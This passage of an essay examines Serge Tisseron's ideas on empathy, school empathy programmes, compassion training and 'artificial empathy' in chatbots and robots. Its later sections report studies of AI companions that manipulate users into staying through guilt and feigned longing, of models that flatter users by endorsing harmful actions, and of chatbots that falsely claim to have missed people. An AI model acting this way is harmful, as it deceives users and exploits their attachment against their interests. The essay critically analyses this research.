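The French education ministry's schools directorate, DGESCO, then included the game in a national experiment with empathy lessons in early 2024. DGESCO's *Bilan de l’expérimentation des cours d’empathie à l’École* covers 467 schools and 10,842 pupils. Violent incidents fell in 47% of the schools and rose in fewer than 1%. Bullying fell in 39% of schools that held about one lesson a month, and in all of those that held at least two a week. But the schools had volunteered, they counted their own incidents over about four months, and DGESCO had no comparison group, only a rising national trend. DGESCO had also written the teaching kit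 that 55% of the schools used. Only 4.1% of the schools chose the Three Figures Game, partly because it requires paid training, and DGESCO does not report their results separately.

Even so, DGESCO describes the game as scientifically validated, and *Le jeu des trois figures*, the guide from the game's association, advertises "demonstrated" effects, citing the 2007–08 trial. Empathy sessions have been standard in French nursery and primary schools since autumn 2024, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, although the evidence falls well short of supporting such a broad policy.

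Research on similar methods is modestly encouraging. Richard (2019), in *Évaluation d’un entraînement basé sur le jeu de faire semblant*, found that pretend play partly improved five-year-olds' understanding of emotions and their control of negative ones, but not their helpfulness. A later study announced by the University of Geneva found better recognition of emotions and a larger emotional vocabulary than in a comparison group. Bagès, Hoareau and Guerrien (2020), in *Play to Reduce Bullying!*, recommend role-playing to teachers and therapists. They used a stronger design than either trial of Tisseron's game, randomly assigning 86 eleven- and twelve-year-olds to three hours of either role-play or videos and discussion about bullying.

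Such gains may not last. In 2018, Paul Connolly and colleagues reported on a large trial in Northern Ireland of Roots of Empathy, a programme in which a baby and its parent regularly visit a class of eight- and nine-year-olds. Teachers saw slightly more helpful behaviour at the end of the year, but the gain later disappeared, and the researchers found no consistent effect on empathy.

None of these studies measured reciprocity, and the omission seems to be common in the field. *Interventions visant à favoriser l'empathie chez les élèves*, a review by Besseling, Cloes and colleagues that started from 4,800 studies, divides empathy into affective, cognitive and behavioural dimensions. A pupil could score highly on all three without ever letting others put themselves in his place.

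### Training compassion

Singer's group has tested its claims more thoroughly. In a 2014 study by Olga Klimecki, Singer, Ricard and Susanne Leiberg, volunteers learned first to share other people's suffering and then to feel compassion, while a comparison group trained its memory. After the empathy training, videos of suffering people made the volunteers feel worse. After the compassion training, this effect reversed, they reported more positive feelings, and a different network of brain regions was active. Everyone who learned compassion had learned empathy first, so the study cannot show what compassion training would do on its own. In an earlier experiment by the same group, short compassion training made people more helpful to strangers in a computer game, but memory training did not.

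Singer's ReSource project trained about 300 adults in Germany for up to nine months. One module cultivated compassion and gratitude, and another taught people to understand their own minds and those of others. Compassion and altruistic behaviour increased mainly after the first module, while understanding of other people's thoughts improved only after the second. These results support Tisseron's distinction between feeling and understanding. They are less encouraging for his game, because swapping roles mostly trains perspective-taking, and perspective-taking training did little to make the adults more generous.

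Singer's method also contains more reciprocity than her definition of compassion does. Both modules included a daily exercise in pairs. One person described an experience while the other listened in silence, and then they swapped roles. In the perspective module, the speaker told the story from the viewpoint of one part of their own personality, and the listener tried to work out which part. Participants felt closer to their partners over the weeks. Those who discovered more unflattering parts of themselves improved more at understanding others, as Tisseron's idea of self-empathy predicts.

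Research on compassion training shares a weakness with research on Tisseron's game. In a 2018 review of meditation trials, Ute Kreplin, Miguel Farias and Inti Brazil found that compassion increased only when the teacher was also an author of the trial or when the comparison group did nothing.

### Results that would favour each position

Bloom is mainly concerned with who gets help, Singer and Ricard with how long the helper can keep going, and Tisseron with how the helper treats the recipient, so more than one of them could be right. A trial with home carers could test all three claims by comparing training in sharing feelings, compassion training, and compassion training combined with regular exchanges in which carer and client say how they see each other.

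Singer and Ricard's view would gain support if the carers who learned compassion were less exhausted a year later, and stayed in the job longer, than those who learned to share feelings. If the carers who learned compassion also divided their time more fairly between clients they liked and clients who needed them more, that would support Bloom's view. Tisseron's view would gain support if clients told an independent interviewer that they felt more respected and better helped by the carers who had taken part in the exchanges. If the clients noticed no difference, reciprocity might still be a moral duty, but Tisseron could no longer present it as the cure for bad help.

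## What the argument implies for machines that simulate empathy

Tisseron thinks good help needs reciprocity, so he worries about helpers that are incapable of it. Companies now sell robots and chatbots that detect a person's emotions and produce responses the person takes as empathic. Tisseron calls this artificial empathy and has written about it for more than a decade.

Most of Tisseron's writing on machines lies outside his two books on empathy. The publisher's summary of *Empathie et manipulations* does not mention machines, and the published extract mentions robotics only as one of the things conspiracy theories claim to explain. The description of the 2024 survey does not mention robots either. His main books on the subject are *Le jour où mon robot m'aimera* ("The day my robot loves me", 2015), *L'emprise insidieuse des machines parlantes* ("The insidious hold of talking machines",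 2020) and *Machines maternelles* ("Maternal machines", 2026). In the second title, "hold" translates *emprise*, his word for the control that opposes empathy.

### The Eliza effect

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published a program called Eliza that imitated a psychotherapist. It searched each typed sentence for keywords and used a stored rule to turn the sentence into a reply. If someone typed that they were unhappy, it might ask how long they had been unhappy. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet she asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. The tendency to believe that a machine understands because of the way it talks is called the Eliza effect.

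Tisseron is more interested in this readiness than in the machines. Papadoudi-Ros (2018) notes in a review of the 2015 book that he asks why we so easily believe that robots have real emotions, and leaves aside whether they ever will. In April's *Le robot, mon ami ?*, the transcript of a 2020 debate, he calls humans the weak link. People try to catch a talking machine out with trick questions, find that it is not very clever, and look forward to the next version.

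In *Le robot doit rester un outil comme un autre* (2018), an opinion piece for the Swiss newspaper *Le Temps*, Tisseron writes that Weizenbaum identified the Eliza effect as "cognitive dissonance", meaning that people know a machine has no emotions and still behave as if it had. The term is misleading, because the psychologist Leon Festinger introduced it in 1957 for the discomfort of holding inconsistent beliefs, which pushes people to give one of them up, and Eliza's users seem to have been comfortable. A heading in the cyberpsychology manual by Tisseron and Tordo better describes the situation as two modes of reasoning that can contradict each other. The same chapter presents the Eliza effect as the risk of believing in reciprocity.

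### Which levels a machine can imitate

Machines imitate cognitive empathy best. In 2025 Katja Schlegel, Nils Sommer and Marcello Mortillaro gave six language models five tests of emotional intelligence, with questions such as what a person in a short scenario probably feels. The models averaged 81% correct, against 56% for people. A machine can also produce the words and expressions of emotional empathy, or shared feeling, but Tisseron is certain that it feels nothing. The Japanese company SoftBank advertised its humanoid robot Pepper as having a heart, but Tisseron told the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin that Pepper has no more heart than a washing machine.

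Tisseron considers understanding without feeling the most useful combination for a manipulator. A robot, however, lacks the motive he finds in human manipulators, a childhood fear of being controlled. He attributes the motive to the manufacturers, who he told Université de Paris have a tremendous desire for power.

At the second level, reciprocal empathy, a machine can supply the signals by returning a glance, greeting a patient by name and asking how they slept. But Tisseron says that empathy fundamentally means accepting the other person's freedom, and a companion that is designed to please and can be switched off by its owner is not free to accept or refuse anyone. The user may still feel recognised, and Tisseron sees this mistake as the main danger. People confide in those who seem to care about them, as lonely adolescents did in jihadist recruiters, and what they tell a machine goes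 to a company. His argument therefore depends heavily on who owns the machine. A program that kept everything on the user's own computer and wasn't used to sell anything could produce the same illusion with much less risk of manipulation.

Machines can, surprisingly, offer part of intersubjective empathy. A chatbot with months of someone's messages may point out that they always quarrel with their partner after visiting their father. This can be both true and new to them, and it requires no inner life in the machine, since a diary might reveal the same pattern. Users who expect to learn something about themselves are therefore not necessarily deluded. But the exchange is not mutual, because the chatbot does not revise its picture of itself as an analyst would. A company that wants its users to come back also has little reason to let its chatbot tell them unwelcome things.

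### A test of empathy towards robots

In 2015 Tisseron, Frédéric Tordo and Ritta Baddoura proposed a test of empathy towards robots based on the levels. It has four dimensions, each with four components (action, emotion, cognition and assistance), for sixteen items in total. The dimensions have the same names as the levels, but their meanings change when the partner is a robot.

| Dimension | With a person | With a robot |
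|---|---|---|
| Self-empathy | Recognising and accepting my own emotions and thoughts | Extending my empathy for myself to a robot that I direct |
| Direct | Putting myself in the other's place | Attributing thoughts, emotions and possible actions to the robot |
| Reciprocal | Accepting that the other may put themselves in my place | Believing that the robot can identify with me, guess my feelings and help me |
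| Intersubjective | Accepting that the other may teach me something about myself | Believing that the robot can tell me about feelings or thoughts I am unaware of |

The upper levels describe openness when applied to people, but beliefs about the machine when applied to robots, and some of those beliefs are false by Tisseron's own account. The test therefore measures something closer to susceptibility to the Eliza effect than to empathy. This suits its practical purpose of identifying the people best able to use robots. Tisseron says that beyond a certain degree of empathy, people find it harder to give a machine orders or replace it.

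The three authors published the model before testing it and announced experiments that would compare human and robot partners. *Drôle de Lampe !* (Burté and Bailly, 2022), a student project in Nancy, applied the model's definitions to a robotic lamp that follows faces and appears to collapse halfway through the session. Pairs of participants had five minutes to agree on what animated it. The students kept eight sessions and chose their hypotheses after watching people with the lamp, so the project cannot validate the test. Validating it would require evidence that the sixteen items fall into four groups and that high scorers treat robots differently from low scorers.

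### Four risks and an economy of attachment

The article in *Le Temps* lists four risks. The first is that a machine's apparent autonomy makes us forget the programmer behind it, and so we entrust ever more information to companies that often care only about profit. Tisseron's example is Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used Facebook data to aim political advertisements at Americans according to their personality. The second risk is that our inner life becomes poorer. We may start to copy robots' simplified facial expressions, and robots shut us in a bubble by responding according to our past choices.

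The third risk is that people will believe a robot can suffer and will endanger themselves to protect it. In the 2020 debate, Tisseron described American soldiers who became depressed when their bomb-disposal robots were damaged, asked for military honours for destroyed ones, or wanted the same machine back whatever the repair cost. The computer scientist Laurence Devillers objected that these were remote-controlled devices, not robots. This makes the attachment more striking, since the soldiers had grown fond of a box on tracks with no voice. For a study published in 2013, Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 bomb-disposal specialists, who described anger and sadness at losing a robot but said these feelings did not affect their work. Their accounts support Tisseron's claim that soldiers become attached to the machines but are evidence against the danger, though soldiers might be reluctant to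 admit to bad decisions.

The last risk is that we come to prefer predictable robots to unpredictable people, and then expect people to be just as available and gratifying. Sherry Turkle, a psychologist at MIT, makes almost the same claim in *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*, an interview with Hayes (2026). She says chatbots become the standard against which people measure their dealings with each other. *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn* (Kitson, 2026) reports interviews with parents whose children are convinced there is a person inside the phone or computer. Such interviews show that the confusion occurs, but not how common it is or how long it lasts.

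By 2026 Tisseron was putting more weight on the business model. In *Les IA sont plus dangereuses que les écrans et les réseaux sociaux*, an interview Élucid published in September 2026, he says that social networks live mainly off the attention economy and that talking machines work differently. A voice creates the illusion of a human presence, so we risk becoming attached to the machine and dependent on it. Élucid's introduction credits him with the idea that AI opens an "economy of attachment" based on extreme personalisation. In TechRadar's *I looked into how AI chatbots respond to emotions*, the child-safety campaigner Tara Steele also describes a move from exploiting attention to exploiting attachment.

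One difference between the two economies is that a social network earns more from advertising the longer people scroll, while the owner of a subscription chatbot has to pay for the computing power each message uses. The chatbot's ideal customer is therefore someone who cannot bring themselves to cancel, even if they seldom talk for long. This difference largely disappears when a chatbot carries advertisements.

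### Is artificial empathy a deception?

In *Vivre avec les robots* ("Living with robots", 2016), the philosophers Paul Dumouchel and Luisa Damiano argue that emotions are ways in which people adjust to each other, each reaction shaping the next, and that they exist in this coordination as much as in either person's head. They therefore reject the assumption behind much of this criticism, that an emotion is a private event which a person then expresses, and that a robot's emotion is fake because it has only the expression. On their account, a robot that responds to someone and alters their response takes part in a real affective exchange, even if nothing inside it resembles a human feeling. In an encyclopedia entry, Damiano accordingly describes empathy in newer approaches as relational, embodied and distributed. On this view, whether a particular robot deceives or harms anyone depends on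 how people use it.

Tisseron made his sharpest statement on the matter in 2015, a year before Dumouchel and Damiano's book, so it was not a reply to them. He attacked the slogan of a European research project, "emotional robot has empathy", as a lie and a poison that encourages people to confuse humans with machines. He would probably reply to Dumouchel and Damiano that they overlook a third party, the manufacturer, which listens and adjusts the machine in its own interest. He could add that coordination is not reciprocity, because the robot cannot withhold coordination.

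The point about the manufacturer holds whichever theory of emotion is right, but the point about reciprocity will convince only those who already think empathy requires a free partner. Dumouchel and Damiano show that a simulated smile need not be a lie. But when a companion app tells a returning user that it missed them, the statement is false on their account as well as on Tisseron's, because while the user was away there was no exchange for an emotion to exist in.

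### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The clearest evidence that companies exploit attachment comes from how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. In 2025 Julian De Freitas, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan Uğuralp examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. In roughly two cases out of five, the app tried to manipulate the user, for example by making them feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or role-playing an attempt to hold them back. In experiments with about 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to fourteen times. One of the six apps, designed for well-being, used none of these tactics, which supports Tisseron's claim that the danger lies in the makers' choices. However, people stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, which is not what we would expect from an economy of attachment.

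Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues studied attachment in trials with about 3,500 people, reported in December 2025. They altered the internal activity of language models to make them seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly, and randomly assigned participants to the versions. Over four weeks, participants found the relationship-seeking versions less enjoyable, yet showed growing signs of attachment and increasingly wanted AI companionship in future. They also came to see the chatbot as more of a friend than a tool. A month of use brought no measurable benefit to their psychological or social health. These trials are the best support for Tisseron's central claim because they show that a machine's simulated interest in a relationship can itself produce attachment.

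A 2025 trial by MIT and OpenAI weakens Tisseron's claim that voice is what makes machines that simulate empathy dangerous. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues assigned 981 adults to nine groups for four weeks. Participants used ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and discussed personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. Those who used it most were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the researchers did not control how much each person used it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. They did assign the voices at random, and the voice groups did no worse overall than the text group. At moderate levels of use, the voice groups were slightly less lonely and less dependent. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether chatbots make people lonelier at all.

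Flattery bears on Tisseron's second risk, the bubble. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deceit or other harm. In experiments with about 2,400 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own, a flattering chatbot made people more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again. Making the chatbot's tone more neutral did not change these results, so simulated warmth was not the cause. A flattering chatbot fails at Tisseron's highest level of empathy because it confirms what users already think of themselves.

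Comparisons of human and artificial empathy bear on the fourth risk. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) gave people AI-written replies to their emotional experiences, telling them that either a human or an AI had written the replies. People found the supposedly human replies more empathic and supportive, especially when the replies expressed shared feeling or care. Many preferred to wait for a human reply rather than receive an AI one immediately. In a 2025 paper by Dariya Ovsyannikova, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and Michael Inzlicht, however, 556 participants rated AI replies as more compassionate than those written by people, including trained crisis responders, even when they knew which was which.

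The two findings are compatible. Rubin's team changed only the label, while Ovsyannikova's team compared replies that differed, and its participants judged messages written to somebody else. People seem to value human empathy because it comes from a person, but a machine can write the better message. This weakens the prediction that we will simply come to prefer machines. Neither team followed participants long enough to see whether using chatbots makes people less patient with their friends, so the second half of Tisseron's fourth risk remains untested.

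### Tisseron's safeguards

Tisseron's general rule in 2018 was that robots should replace people only in tasks that involve no contact with other people, especially dangerous, dirty or repetitive ones. Wherever there is a relationship, the robot should be a tool that helps a professional do the job better. He added three kinds of measure:

- **Legal:** protect privacy and free choice, and ban advertisements that present robots as having emotions. Delahaye, in *Le cri d'alarme d'un psychanalyste*, adds a right to silence connected chips, from the 2015 book.
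- **Technical:** make machines easy to switch off and give them reminders of what they are, such as transparent casings. The 2015 book would also rule out a human, childlike or animal appearance, give robots less personality, and limit attachment and reciprocity.
- **Educational:** teach programming from primary school, and have children build robots and take them apart.

The rule about appearance seems the weakest. Soldiers became attached to a box-like robot, and Eliza was only text. *La relation empathique homme/robot* (2021) suggests that we bond more easily with robots that don't look like us, as a child does with a cuddly toy, and may find very lifelike ones repulsive. Limits on personality and on claims of affection have better support, since Kirk's trials show that a chatbot's relationship-seeking matters. The off switch matters too, because some apps try to stop users from leaving.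 Reminders probably help a little, since an AI label makes replies feel less empathic, but Weizenbaum's secretary knew Eliza was a program and still wanted to talk to it in private.

COMETS, the ethics committee of France's national research centre (CNRS), took a similar position in *The phenomenon of attachment to ‘social’ robots* (2024). It warned of dependence, manipulation and withdrawal from other people, while accepting that such robots might ease loneliness or help people learn. The committee cites Tisseron several times, so its agreement is not independent confirmation. It addresses its five recommendations to researchers, whose work on "engagement" helps companies strengthen users' attachment. The recommendations include ethics training, scrutiny of design choices, and large, long-term studies of users.

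COMETS also provides evidence for and against Tisseron's faith in education. It observes that researchers seem protected from attachment to robots whose workings they know. But it also describes students who helped Weizenbaum with Eliza and tended to think the program understood them. It gives the further example of Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who declared in 2022 that the company's LaMDA system was sentient. Children who take a robot apart at school may therefore learn how it works and still become attached to it.

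Tisseron has since changed his general rule. In a March 2026 talk, reported in *At Ludoviales, Serge Tisseron warns* (Fourcaud, 2026), he said we must learn to treat AI as a colleague rather than a tool, because it makes too many errors for us to rely on it as we rely on a tool. He sensibly wants users to question what it tells them. But people also trust their colleagues, feel loyal to them and expect some loyalty in return. In the same talk, he accused designers of using deceptive anthropomorphism to keep us hooked. Users would also need to check an unreliable tool, but they would not expect it to care about them.
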